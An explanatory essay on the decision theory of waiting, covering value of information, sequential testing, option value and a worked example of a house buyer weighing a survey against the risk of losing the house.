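# Waiting as an action: decisions in which options expire and consequences accrue while the agent gathers information

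## What a decision-maker does when it waits for information

A decision-maker can often postpone a choice to gather more information. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, includes the question of when this is worth doing. Events continue while the decision-maker inquires, so the information has to be worth more than what is lost by waiting.

Suppose a buyer in England has had an offer on a house accepted but does not know what state the roof is in. The buyer can order a survey, in which a professional inspects the building and reports on its condition. According to *House surveys*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, a survey costs from a few hundred pounds to more than £1,000, and the report should take no longer than five days for the simpler surveys and ten for the most thorough. This example assumes a week. The report may well change what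 the buyer does. Which? gives the example of a buyer who learns of £10,000 worth of repairs and asks for that much off the price, and RICS, the surveyors' professional body, adds that a buyer may decide against the house altogether.

Meanwhile, the house may go to someone else. Neither side is bound until they exchange contracts, so a seller who receives a higher offer before then can accept it, a practice known as gazumping. Estate agents must pass on every offer, even after the seller has accepted one, according to Which?'s *Gazumping explained*. A gazumped buyer loses the house and the money spent on the survey. Sales also fall through for many other reasons. The UK government's *Home buying and selling reform roadmap* (2026) puts the average time from accepted offer to completion at around 120 days, and the share of transactions that fall through at around one in three.

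The buyer can go ahead without a survey, walk away, or wait a week for the report. All three are decisions, though it is natural to count only the first two.

### Options, evidence and stopping rules

In decision theory, an agent is whoever makes the choice, such as a person, a firm or a committee. Its option set is everything it can choose at a given moment. The house buyer's option set contains buying, withdrawing and waiting. An agent waits when it chooses none of the substantive options for now, whether it spends the time gathering information, thinking or doing nothing. Waiting is how an agent defers a choice, leaving it to its later self, to someone else or to events.

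The agent does not know how each option would turn out, but it can assign a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each outcome. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the agent thinks a state is, and a utility is a number that represents how good an outcome would be. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Standard theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

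In an invented example, a factory inspector decides whether to accept or reject a batch of parts. Accepting a good batch is worth 10, accepting a bad one is worth −30, and rejecting any batch is worth 0. Four in five batches are good. Accepting therefore has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so an inspector who must choose at once should accept.

Now suppose the inspector looks at one part first. One part in ten is defective in a good batch, and three in ten in a bad batch. If the part is defective, Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, raises the probability of a bad batch from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. Accepting now has a negative expected utility, so the inspector should reject. If the part works, the inspector accepts with somewhat more confidence than before. The expected utility of looking first, averaged over both results in proportion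 to their probabilities, is 3.

The difference between 3 and 2 is the value of information, the expected gain from choosing after the news arrives instead of before. An inspector who can test a part for less than 1 should test it. The value comes entirely from the chance that the news will change the choice, so a survey has no such value to a buyer who would pay the same price for the house whatever the surveyor found.

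A stopping rule determines when to stop gathering information and choose. Armitage's encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis* describes a simple one, in which a survey continues until the researchers have found a preset number of people with some characteristic, however many households that takes. Another rule weighs each further observation and stops as soon as the expected gain is too small to justify making it. Applied one observation at a time, this rule can stop an agent too early, because several results together might change the choice even when no single result would. The full calculation, called dynamic programming, works backwards from the last observation the agent could make.

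Stopping matters most when the choice that follows is irreversible, meaning that the agent cannot undo it or can do so only at a heavy loss. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes most business investment this way. The money a firm spends on a plant is a sunk cost that it cannot recover, but the firm can usually delay the project and learn more about prices and costs before it commits. Buying a house is similar, since the buyer can sell it again but cannot recover the fees.

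### A short history of stopping problems

The modern theory began with weapons tests. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) retells the story from the recollections of W. Allen Wallis, who directed a wartime group of statisticians at Columbia University. Testing new ordnance meant firing thousands of rounds. A general told Wallis that an experienced observer could tell after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, when a weapon was far better or worse than hoped, and asked whether a mechanical rule could end such tests early. Wallis discussed the problem with the economist Milton Friedman, and they took it to the mathematician Abraham Wald. Wald first suspected that tests that could stop early would be less powerful than the existing ones. Two days after their first meeting, he telephoned to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them.

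In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald (1945) presented the result as a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator first sets the tolerable risk of each kind of mistake, then tracks a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be under one hypothesis than under the other.

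For the inspector's batch, the ratio of "bad batch" to "good batch" starts at 1. Each defective part multiplies it by 3, since such parts are three times as common in bad batches, and each working part multiplies it by 7/9. If the inspector tolerates a 5 per cent risk of either mistake, Wald's formulas set the limits at 19 and 1/19. The inspector rejects the batch once the ratio reaches 19, accepts it once the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise draws another part. Three defective parts in a row are enough to reject the batch, and twelve working parts in a row are enough to accept it. A mixed run takes longer. Armitage reports that Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same two risks needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

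The batch waits while its parts are tested. Each test may cost money, but accepting and rejecting the batch both remain possible, and each option is worth as much after fifty tests as before the first. Armitage saw that the method depends on results arriving quickly. It could not be used to judge a social or medical policy whose effect takes five years to appear.

Mathematicians later studied such questions under the name optimal stopping. An agent watches a sequence of random events and may stop at any point for a reward that depends on what it has seen. In some of these problems, continuing costs money, as when an owner selling a house receives an offer each day and pays for each further day of advertising. In others, options disappear. In the secretary problem, which several people solved around 1960, an employer interviews candidates in random order, can rank those seen so far, and must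 accept or reject each one on the spot. For a long list, the employer has the best chance of hiring the top candidate by rejecting roughly the first 37 per cent and then hiring the first who is better than all of them. This rule finds the best candidate only about 37 per cent of the time, partly because the best may be among those the employer rejects while learning about the field.

Economists came to the problem through conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that when an economic activity's environmental costs are uncertain, in certain important cases the uncertainty itself lowers the net benefit of going ahead, so an efficient policy would restrict the activity to some extent. For example, if a government floods a wild valley for a reservoir and people later come to prize the valley, it cannot bring the valley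 back, but if it waits, it can still build next year. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Economists now call the extra worth of being able to choose later "option value", a term that appears in the title of Henry (1974), *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates the 1974 result as a case for delay when future benefits are uncertain, the investment is irreversible and the agent may learn more, even if waiting has a cost. Under the paper's formal definition, the irreversibility effect holds if an agent that will learn a lot keeps at least as much flexibility as one that will learn little. This is a reason to lean towards delay, but other considerations can outweigh it. The original results cover all-or-nothing choices and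 linear benefits, and several later economists argued that the effect often fails outside those conditions. Narain and colleagues answer that it holds broadly, with two exceptions they consider unimportant in practice. For the timing of an individual project, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) concludes that an agent should invest only when the costs of deferring exceed the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

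### What the picture of free waiting leaves out

In practice, people often rely on a simpler idea than any of these. They treat waiting as a pause in which they lose nothing, keep every option open, and become better informed. They therefore think it prudent to wait a little longer whenever an important question is still unanswered.

For an agent that maximises expected utility, free information never has a negative value. The inspector who looks at one part, for example, cannot expect to do worse than the inspector who looks at none. This theorem relies on the agent being able to ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway, so that option must still be available and worth as much as before. Both conditions hold for the batch on the bench but not for the house.

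The conservation argument has a similar limit. In the valley, only building is irreversible, so waiting leaves both options open. But a house buyer who waits may lose that particular house for good. Because waiting can also be irreversible, a general preference for keeping options open is not enough to decide whether to buy now or wait.

While a decision-maker waits for information, options can lapse, meaning they are lost because time passed or someone else acted. The lapse rate is the chance per unit of time that an open option will lapse. Buyers can sometimes pay to reduce it. Which? describes exclusivity agreements, under which the seller takes a fee and negotiates with no one else for a set period, though a determined seller can wait for the period to end and then sell to another buyer. The UK government wants to go further and require contracts that bind both parties earlier, with exceptions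 for legitimate reasons to withdraw. Such a contract would protect the buyer against a lapse but limit the buyer's own freedom to leave. Conveyancers, the lawyers who handle property transfers, were divided in the government's consultation, with 45 per cent in favour of the proposal and 38 per cent against. Some feared that clients would have to commit before the legal checks were complete. To make the information available earlier, the government would require sellers to prepare searches and a condition report before putting a house on the market, and would introduce binding contracts only once that system was established. Scotland already requires a survey before marketing, so a buyer there can read one without first putting an agreed purchase at risk.

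Waiting also has running costs, which are what the agent or others lose during each period of waiting, whatever the agent chooses later. The buyer's rent is one, if the buyer would otherwise have moved sooner. The survey fee is a price for information and is counted separately, since it stays the same whether the report takes three days or three weeks. Running costs are easy to overlook when they fall on other people, such as a seller who has taken the house off the market for this buyer, or anyone whose own move depends on the sale.

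Waiting also exposes the agent to drift, which is change in the status quo that happens without any act of the agent. The status quo is the course of events that continues if the agent does not intervene. Setfords (2026), an English law firm, lists interest rates, mortgage offers and personal circumstances among the things that can change while a purchase drags on. Buildings can drift too, and the most thorough RICS survey describes what is likely to happen if the owner leaves the defects alone. Drift can harm the agent even if no option lapses. The house may still be for sale at the agreed price after interest rates have risen, but the purchase may no longer be a good one, or one the buyer can afford. Staying put may also have become worse if the landlord has raised the rent, in which case a buyer who compares the house with last month's situation is comparing it with an option that is no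 longer available.

The survey may still be worth waiting for. A week's delay may be a small drawback if the survey spares the buyer a ruinous roof repair, and some changes during the week may even help, as when a nervous seller lowers the price. The buyer needs to weigh all the effects of waiting, including how it affects the choice that will remain at the end of the week.

That comparison becomes harder to make the longer the agent waits. A buyer who loses a house to a rival is told about it. But no one may tell the buyer when a mortgage offer has too few weeks left for the purchase to go through, or when the seller has lost patience and begun talking to someone else. The buyer still has reports to read and questions for the surveyor, so the choice feels as open as it did at the start. An agent in that position may not notice that, by waiting, it has already settled the choice.

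## Whether waiting is itself a choice

The argument that the house buyer makes a choice by waiting for the survey runs as follows:

1. The buyer could act now, by going ahead or by withdrawing.
2. Doing neither this week has different results from doing one of them.
3. The buyer can foresee this, at least roughly.
4. So waiting belongs in the buyer's option set, and the buyer must assess it like any other option.

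### James and Howard

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), gave an early version of this argument while defending the right to religious faith without conclusive evidence. James uses "option" to mean a decision between two hypotheses, not one of the things an agent can choose. Such a decision is forced if the person cannot avoid it. Someone told to go out with an umbrella or without one can avoid the decision by staying at home. But someone told to accept a truth or go without it has no third course. A decision is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the person cannot easily reverse it later. James's example is an invitation to join Nansen's North Pole expedition.

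James thinks religion presents a forced and momentous decision. A person who puts off belief until better evidence arrives avoids an error if religion is false, but loses its benefits if it is true. James compares this person to a man who hesitates indefinitely to propose to a woman because he is not perfectly sure she will be an angel once they are married, and who thereby loses her as decisively as if he had married someone else.

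The comparison depends on the word "indefinitely". A suitor who hesitates for a week can still propose, just as the buyer can still try to buy after the survey. Unlike the buyer, though, the suitor cannot get the evidence he wants by waiting, because it would come only after the wedding. If he waits until he is sure, he will never propose.

A decision can also be forced without mattering much. Any decision, even whether to take an umbrella, is forced if one words it as doing something or not doing it. Not acting is therefore always logically possible, but whether it does any harm depends on the facts. James accepts that it often does none. It makes no difference to most people whether they have a theory of X-rays, so they do best to keep weighing the reasons. A judge, by contrast, has to rule on the best evidence available at the time.

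James was writing about belief, and he admits that people cannot believe things at will. The argument is simpler for actions, which James links to belief in a footnote. Because belief shows itself in action, a person who suspends judgement about religion meanwhile acts more or less as if it were false. Likewise, the buyer who suspends judgement about the house keeps paying rent.

Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who coined the term "decision analysis" (OR/MS Today, *Engineering Good Decisions*, 2026), described a decision as "an irrevocable allocation of resources." According to Princeton University's *What is a decision?*, he introduced the phrase in 1966 to distinguish commitments from plans. In a later textbook, Howard and Ali Abbas gave the example of a person who resolves to diet. The resolution is only an intention. The person makes the decision at a meal, by not ordering the usual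 dessert, and this omission counts as a decision because nothing the person eats tomorrow can change that meal.

Time is also a resource, and nobody can get it back. Someone still thinking about where to go on holiday has spent some time, but chooses the holiday only when they book it. On this definition, the waiting buyer has decided how to use the week but not yet whether to buy the house.

McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, a textbook in Howard's tradition, count even doing nothing as a commitment of resources, because the agent has rejected an opportunity. This is clearly true of a company that lets a tender close without bidding. It is less obvious for the buyer, who has rejected nothing and may still buy. But the buyer has accepted moving later and some risk of losing the house, which is enough to make waiting worth assessing. McNamee and Celona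 advise agents to include waiting for more information among the alternatives, and to count both the money it costs and the time during which competitors may act. They also warn that some uncertainties, like the suitor's, last until the results are in.

### Decisions that just happen

People rarely consider most of the things they could do on a given day, so it may seem artificial to say they chose not to do them. Gilboa and Wang (2018), in *Rational Status Quo*, write that some decisions "just happen". They begin with Mary, who wakes up and goes to work. She could have resigned that morning, and economists would normally say that she decided to keep her job, but she never thought of resigning.

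They ask when an observer can nevertheless treat such behaviour as rational. In their model, the agent has met a number of cases, which can be any relevant news, such as a good review at work or a colleague's resignation. She also has several theories, each assigning a probability to every type of case. One theory holds that the status quo is the best option available, and its rivals favour alternatives. A theory's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives to all the cases she has met. She keeps to the status quo, without needing to reconsider it, as long as no rival has a higher likelihood than the theory that favours it.

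Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month at work is either good or bad. Each month has a 70 per cent chance of being good if Mary's job is the best one for her, and a 40 per cent chance if she would do better elsewhere. After three good months and two bad ones, the likelihood is 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 0.031, for the theory that her job is best, and 0.4³ × 0.6², or about 0.023, for the theory that she would do better elsewhere, so she stays. After another bad month, the likelihoods are about 0.009 and 0.014, and she leaves or, on another reading of the model, at least considers leaving.

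The model rules out certain patterns of choice. If each of two sets of cases would keep Mary in her job, the two sets combined must also keep her there. If a set of cases would make her leave, several copies of that set must do the same. So only the proportions of good and bad news matter, which makes Mary too easily unsettled, because a single bad month at the very start would be enough. Gilboa and Wang therefore offer a more general version in which a rival theory's likelihood has to exceed the current theory's by a margin. If it had to be more than ten times as high, Mary would tolerate three bad months at the start and reconsider after the fourth. Their example is a person who dismisses one hate crime against their ethnic group as an aberration but decides to emigrate after ten.

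Even under this version, if news of a certain kind makes a person abandon the status quo, more news of the same kind cannot bring that person back to it. Gilboa and Wang admit that a reasonable person might sometimes break this rule. For instance, a pop star's endorsement may win customers for a product until the advertising becomes so heavy that they grow suspicious.

The model also helps distinguish people who have learned something from people who had not been thinking. Changing the default option in a pension scheme can greatly affect what employees choose. An employee who moves to the new default may reasonably take it as a sign of what most people prefer. It is harder to explain why an employee would respond to the change by moving to some other plan, and Gilboa and Wang regard this as stronger evidence of an irrational attachment to the old plan.

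If Mary's behaviour fits these conditions, she can sensibly go to work without reviewing her career every morning, but resigning is still an option. Under the model, she need not deliberate each day if the evidence supports staying over leaving, and that comparison would make no sense if she could not leave.

The likelihood test is also a poor guide when some mistakes are worse than others, because it compares how well the theories fit the evidence and ignores how much Mary would lose by acting on the wrong one. An agent who maximised expected utility would consider every theory and its stakes, and might leave even while the theory in favour of staying still fitted the evidence better. The model also ignores when cases occur, and it assumes that an agent with no data keeps to the status quo. If Mary has a job offer that expires on Friday and nobody reminds her, no new case will prompt her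 to reconsider before then.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Another objection comes from ethics. Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and assessing waiting like any other option seems to ignore that difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, if the difference has no moral weight, nobody should object to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible, and there should be an outcry at the failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, think that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, but almost all their opponents disagree.

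Suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of dying without an operation and a 10 per cent chance of dying from it. A doctor who counts both deaths equally will operate, while one who thinks killing a patient is more than twice as bad as letting one die will not. They weigh the outcomes differently, but both are choosing between operating and not operating. Some philosophers would rather forbid certain acts outright than weigh them, but a doctor can follow a rule against operating only if not operating is also an option.

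Whether an agent deserves blame for an omission is therefore a separate question from whether the omission was an option. The ethical distinction depends on this, since a person allows a harm only if they could have done something to prevent it. "Like any other option" in the argument's conclusion should mean that waiting also needs a justification. It need not mean that an agent is as much to blame for what happens while it waits as for what it causes directly.

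Waiting does not always count as merely allowing harm, and philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between doing and allowing. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard, 2024) examines Philippa Foot's account in terms of sequences, Warren Quinn's in terms of action and inaction, and the counterfactual tests of Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Bennett. The line is hard to draw when an agent has already started something harmful. Suppose a farmer opens a sluice gate, then notices a walker downstream while there is still time to close it. If the farmer stands and watches, the flood is still the farmer's doing. However this waiting is classified, the farmer has the same two options, to close the gate or leave it open. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) describes Hanna's argument that promising ways of showing that allowing oneself to have done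 harm is worse than merely allowing harm seem to imply that it is as bad as doing harm, and vice versa.

### What "wait" stands for

Waiting may not be a definite option, because "wait" describes only what the agent will do next. For the factory inspector, looking at one part first had an expected utility of 3 only because the inspector then accepted the batch if the part worked and rejected it otherwise. After looking, the inspector could instead accept the batch regardless (expected utility 2), reject it regardless (0), or accept it only if the part is defective (−1). All four plans begin with the same look, so looking has no definite value until the rest of the plan is specified.

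One answer is that the agent chooses among plans, which specify what to do after each possible piece of news. A buyer can compare buying today with a plan to wait a week and then buy unless the survey is bad.

*Decision theory as an aid to private choice* (2012) describes a real 55-year-old patient who in 1989 had to choose between having an arthritic hip replaced immediately (CUT) and delaying surgery for about ten years (WAIT). The surgeon advised WAIT. The patient used the dilemma as a case study in a middle-school course on decision skills, combining the surgeon's judgements of fact with the patient's own values. By the end, most of the students voted for CUT, and the patient had reached the same conclusion. The surgeon acknowledged having underplayed certain considerations and agreed to operate. The class could compare the two options because WAIT meant a delay of roughly known length,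 rather than an indefinite one, so they could estimate how many more years the patient would spend on the old hip.

A plan is not a commitment in Howard's sense. A buyer who plans to decide next Friday has committed only the days until then, and on Friday may ask for a second survey instead. A prudent buyer will therefore judge the value of waiting by what they are likely to do on Friday, which may differ from what they plan now. This difference matters more when one delay follows another.

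### Leaving the choice to oneself, another person or events

An agent who plans to wait also needs to settle who will choose when the wait is over. Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, says that an agent who defers leaves the decision to its future self, to someone else or to nature, meaning the course of events.

The buyer who waits for the survey puts off the decision until they know more about the roof. Many economic theories explain this kind of delay by what people will learn or how their preferences will change. Others treat it as procrastination about deciding.

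The buyer might instead ask a sister who is a builder to decide. People usually justify delegation by the other person's greater knowledge, but Hill doubts that this is always the reason. Data on mutual funds suggest that investors may pay managers more than the managers' extra information is worth. Hill suggests that some investors delegate because they are not sure how to invest, and he models what they would pay to avoid choosing. Delegation also carries the risk that neither person will choose, because the sister may think she has only given an opinion while the buyer thinks she is handling the matter.

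The two of them have then left the purchase to events without meaning to. Hill treats sticking with the status quo as deferral to nature, and some people do this deliberately, as when a buyer lets a seller's deadline pass without replying. Another buyer may intend to choose on Friday, when the report arrives, but if the seller accepts a higher offer on Thursday, there will be no decision left to make about that house. When an agent says that it has deferred a choice, it is therefore worth asking who will be able to make it, and whether that person knows the choice is theirs.

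### Unnoticed, impossible and open-ended choices

An employee receives a letter offering a better pension plan to anyone who applies by 31 March, and leaves it unopened until April. She never considered the offer, so in the everyday sense she did not choose to turn it down. But she could have opened the letter, learned of the offer and applied, and her pension will be smaller because she did not. We can fairly call staying in the old plan one of her options, and a bad one. If the letter had never arrived and she had no other way to learn of the offer, she would lose just as much money, but there would be nothing in her conduct to assess.

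Standard decision theory does little to distinguish these situations because it starts from a given list of options. Douven (2002), in *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, calls it a fiction that an agent is simply given its options. Mullen (2018) likewise observes that, under the theory, an agent should choose the best option, and asks what counts as an option. The letter example suggests counting options the agent could reasonably have found out about as well as those it had in mind.

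Sometimes an agent could not have acted in time. A train driver comes round a bend and sees a fallen tree 300 metres ahead, but the train needs 800 metres to stop. The driver cannot stop short of the tree, and so has not deferred doing so. The driver can still brake to make the collision less violent, and hesitating over that would be a choice with consequences. The railway may also have had the choice, months earlier, to cut back the trees. The phrase "the train failed to stop" does not specify who, if anyone, was waiting, or when.

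Being unsure what to do is different from being unable to act. James closes with a passage by James Fitzjames Stephen about travellers on a mountain pass in snow and mist. If they stand still they will freeze, and if they take the wrong path they will fall to their deaths. They do not know whether there is a right path. But they can walk, so standing still is one of their options, and they know its outcome.

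When a choice has no deadline, acting later may have almost the same results as acting now. A person deciding whether to repaint a spare room can wait a year and lose very little. Waiting is still an option here, but it matters so little that the person hardly needs to think about it. Delay can still do harm when an option never expires. Mary can resign from her job on any working day. If she would be happier elsewhere, each year she stays is a year she could have spent in a better job, even though she remains just as free to resign.

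## Putting waiting into a decision model

A buyer considering one house and one survey can list every plan for waiting and compare them. If the decision runs for ten weeks and new information arrives each week, there are too many plans to list, so decision theorists use dynamic programming, working backwards from the last week.

### Beliefs, open options and time

In the model, the state of the world is everything that affects the outcome, whether or not the agent can see it. For the buyer, this includes the condition of the roof. The agent's beliefs, b, give a probability for each possible state. O is the set of substantive options still open, and t is the time, counted in periods such as weeks.

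V(t, b, O) is the value of the agent's position, meaning the expected utility it can look forward to if it chooses well from now on. It satisfies a recursive equation, known as a Bellman equation after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(t, b, O) = max { max over o in O of U(t, b, o),  g(t, b) + E[V(t + 1, b′, O′)] }

The value now is the larger of two quantities, the expected utility of the best open option and the value of waiting. The value of waiting is this period's gain or loss plus the expected value of the agent's position next period.

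U(t, b, o) is the expected utility of taking option o at once. It depends on t because of drift, such as a rise in mortgage rates. g(t, b) is what the agent gains or loses by waiting during the period, including running costs and the price of any information it buys. It can be positive, as when a landlord who puts off selling a flat collects another month's rent.

The primes on b′ and O′ denote next period's values, which may differ from the current ones. b′ represents the agent's beliefs after it has accounted for what it has learned, including which options have lapsed, and for changes in the state itself, since a roof that is sound today may leak after a storm. O′ is the set of options that remain. E is the probability-weighted average over everything the agent does not yet know.

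If every substantive option has lapsed, the agent can only wait, and V is the value of the status quo from then on. That value need not be zero. Someone who measures every outcome against the status quo can set it to zero, but then has to account for drift in the status quo itself.

The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) sets out the standard stopping problem, in which the agent receives one reward in each period it continues, another when it stops and nothing afterwards. The agent sees the current state before each choice and can stop at any time. The equation above allows for a hidden state and for options that disappear. Both versions assume that the agent will choose well later. If the buyer is likely to put off the decision needlessly next week too, V overstates the value of waiting.

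### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note by proving that free information never lowers expected utility. Several people had reached similar results earlier, according to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024). Frank Ramsey had proved one in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published closely related arguments in 1931.

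The proof is short. Suppose an observation has several possible results, numbered k, and the agent has several possible acts, numbered j. Let f(k, j) be the expected utility of act j if the result is k, multiplied by the probability of that result. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result. One that does not look must choose a single act for all of them. The theorem follows from the inequality

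Σₖ maxⱼ f(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(k, j)

The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has looked could still choose the same act every time. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each American state does at least as well, by its own measure, as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

Waiting for a survey violates two of the theorem's premises. One is that the information is free, and Ahmed and Salow stress that free information must require no time or lost opportunities, as well as no money. The buyer pays a fee and puts off moving.

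The agent must also have equivalent acts available before and after the observation. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Asked whether he is sure it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. A survey doesn't use up the house the way Costello's test used up the match, but if the option to buy lapses during the survey, the left side of the inequality includes a purchase that the buyer can no longer make.

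The theorem also has premises unrelated to delay. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. The observer may buy a bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 52, a look leaves 51, 52 and 53 as possibilities. Two of these are odd, so the observer bets on odd and loses. Looking leads to a losing bet at every position, so the observer does better not to look. This counterexample depends on the disputed idea that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Free information can also have negative value for an agent with imprecise probabilities. Neither problem affects the buyer here, who has definite probabilities and can read the surveyor's report.

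### The buyer's calculation

Suppose the house is worth 100 to the buyer if it is sound and −80 if it is not, and not buying is worth 0. The buyer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the house is sound. Buying now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28, so a buyer who had to choose today should buy.

A perfect survey takes a week and costs 4. There is a 60 per cent chance that the surveyor finds the house sound and the buyer gains 100. Otherwise the buyer does not buy and gains nothing. The buyer pays the fee in either case, so if the seller guarantees to keep the house for the buyer, waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 4 = 56, twice as much as buying now.

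Suppose there is no guarantee, and the house goes off the market during the week with probability q, whether or not it is sound. The buyer then gains from a sound house only if it is still for sale, so waiting is worth 60(1 − q) − 4. This is more than 28 only if q is below 7/15, or about 47 per cent. If q is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 44, and if q is 60 per cent, it is worth 20.

The theorem helps to explain the break-even figure. If the survey were free and the option to buy could not lapse, the survey would raise the buyer's expected utility from 28 to 60, a gain of 32. The fee reduces the gain to 28, and each percentage point of lapse risk reduces it by another 0.6, so it reaches zero when the risk is about 47 per cent.

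Other costs of waiting lower that limit, even if the survey is just as informative. If another week's rent and inconvenience cost 2, the buyer should wait only if q is below about 43 per cent. If instead rising mortgage rates will reduce the value of a sound house to 90 next week, the limit is about 41 per cent.

### Lapses that carry information

Houses do not lapse at random. Other buyers may have noticed the same fresh paintwork or had their own surveys done, and good houses may sell sooner as a result. Suppose a sound house lapses during the week with probability 0.5 and an unsound one with probability 0.1. The week can then end in four ways:

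| | Still for sale | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Unsound | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The chance that the house is both sound and still for sale is only 0.30, so the value of waiting is 0.30 × 100 − 4 = 26, and the buyer should buy now. A buyer who used the overall chance of a lapse, which is 0.34 and well under the limit of 0.47, would value waiting at 60 × 0.66 − 4 = 35.6 and would mistakenly order the survey.

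The average lapse rate is misleading because it includes unsound houses, which the buyer would turn down after a perfect survey anyway. The buyer loses nothing when one of these goes to someone else, so only the lapse rate of sound houses matters. At 50 per cent, that rate is over the limit. The buyer should therefore ask an estate agent how quickly good houses sell in the area.

A house that is still for sale after a week is also less likely to be sound. From the table, the probability is 0.30/0.66, or about 45 per cent, down from 60 per cent a week earlier. The house's condition has not changed, but a buyer who waited without getting a survey would now value the purchase at about 2 instead of 28. After a second week without a sale, the probability would fall to about 32 per cent, and the house would no longer be worth buying without a survey.

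Economists have studied this inference in housing markets. Taylor (1999), in *Time-on-the-market as a sign of quality*, analyses what buyers can infer from how long a house has been for sale and how sellers respond. For example, a seller may set a very high initial price so that later buyers learn less about the house from its failure to sell. Tucker, Zhang and Zhu (2012), in *Days on Market and Homes Sales*, examined a policy change in Massachusetts. Homes that displayed an above-average number of days on the market when the policy changed lost about $32,000 in sale price relative to similar homes in Rhode Island. The loss fell mainly on homes in towns with older houses and higher flood risks, where buyers had more reason to worry about hidden faults. This suggests that buyers were inferring quality from time on the market, rather than just noticing the newest listings.

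*Stopping problems with an unknown state* (2022) gives the example of a company interviewing a candidate who may receive other offers in the meantime. Good candidates may receive offers faster than bad ones. If they do, the company should treat the lack of other offers as some evidence against a candidate who is still available after many interviews, even if the candidate did well in all of them.

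The absence of a lapse can also be good news. In *Balancing Suspense and Surprise*, Alaa and van der Schaar model a decision-maker who must predict whether an adverse event is coming before it happens, as when doctors watch a hospital patient who may suddenly deteriorate. Each hour without a crisis makes it more likely that the patient was never in danger, so the doctors can become more confident without ordering tests. But in one simulated run, the event was on its way, and a decision-maker who only watched became steadily surer that it was not, a mistake that tests would have corrected sooner.

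### Less evidence as a deadline nears

The factory inspector who followed Wald's rule used the same two limits on the likelihood ratio throughout. That makes sense if testing can continue as long as necessary. If the inspector must report by five o'clock, the limits should move closer together during the afternoon.

As a deadline approaches, an agent needs less confidence to stop looking, because less evidence remains that could change its mind. This is easiest to see when the deadline is certain and looking carries no penalty. Suppose an agent must choose between two equally important hypotheses, and each observation points to the true one 55 per cent of the time. With one observation left, an agent that is already more than 55 per cent sure has no reason to make it, because even a contrary result would leave the same hypothesis ahead. The threshold is about 60 per cent with two observations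 left and about 88 per cent with ten, so an agent that is 70 per cent sure should keep looking if ten remain and answer if only two do. If each observation carries a penalty, the agent should stop even sooner.

The 55 per cent figure comes from simulations in Frazier and Yu's *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, which also studies deadlines that arrive at a random time. The agent incurs a small penalty for each period of delay, a larger one for a wrong answer, and another if the deadline arrives before it has answered. It knows the probability distribution of the deadline but not when the deadline will arrive. At each step it uses a Bellman equation to compare the loss from answering now with the loss from making at least one more observation, including the possibility that the deadline arrives while it waits.

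Frazier and Yu prove that the confidence needed to answer never rises over time under two main conditions. First, missing the deadline must be at least as bad as guessing, since otherwise an uncertain agent might prefer to let time run out. Second, the chance of the deadline arriving soon must never fall as time passes. If that chance is constant, the agent faces the same problem at every step, so the required confidence stays the same. If it grows, gathering more information becomes riskier and the required confidence falls.

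The second condition can fail. Suppose a grant scheme may close on Friday but will stay open for another year if it does not. An applicant who is unsure which project to propose should settle for less evidence on Thursday than on the following Monday, because if the scheme is still open on Monday, there is plenty of time to decide.

Uncertainty about the deadline is a reason to act sooner. When Frazier and Yu made the deadline less predictable in the simulations but kept its average date the same, the confidence the agent needed before acting began to fall earlier. Late answers were less accurate than early ones, even though the agent was following the best possible rule. An agent that has taken a long time to decide has usually seen mixed evidence, and by then it has to accept a weaker case.

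These results assume that the deadline is unrelated to the question the agent is trying to answer. Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues drop that assumption in *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025). They return to the company interviewing a candidate, with strong candidates leaving sooner than weak ones. In one of their examples, a strong candidate is worth 1 to the company and a weak one −1, so hiring is worthwhile if the candidate is more likely to be strong than weak. By the end of the hiring period, 37 per cent of strong candidates would still be available, compared with 67 per cent of weak ones.

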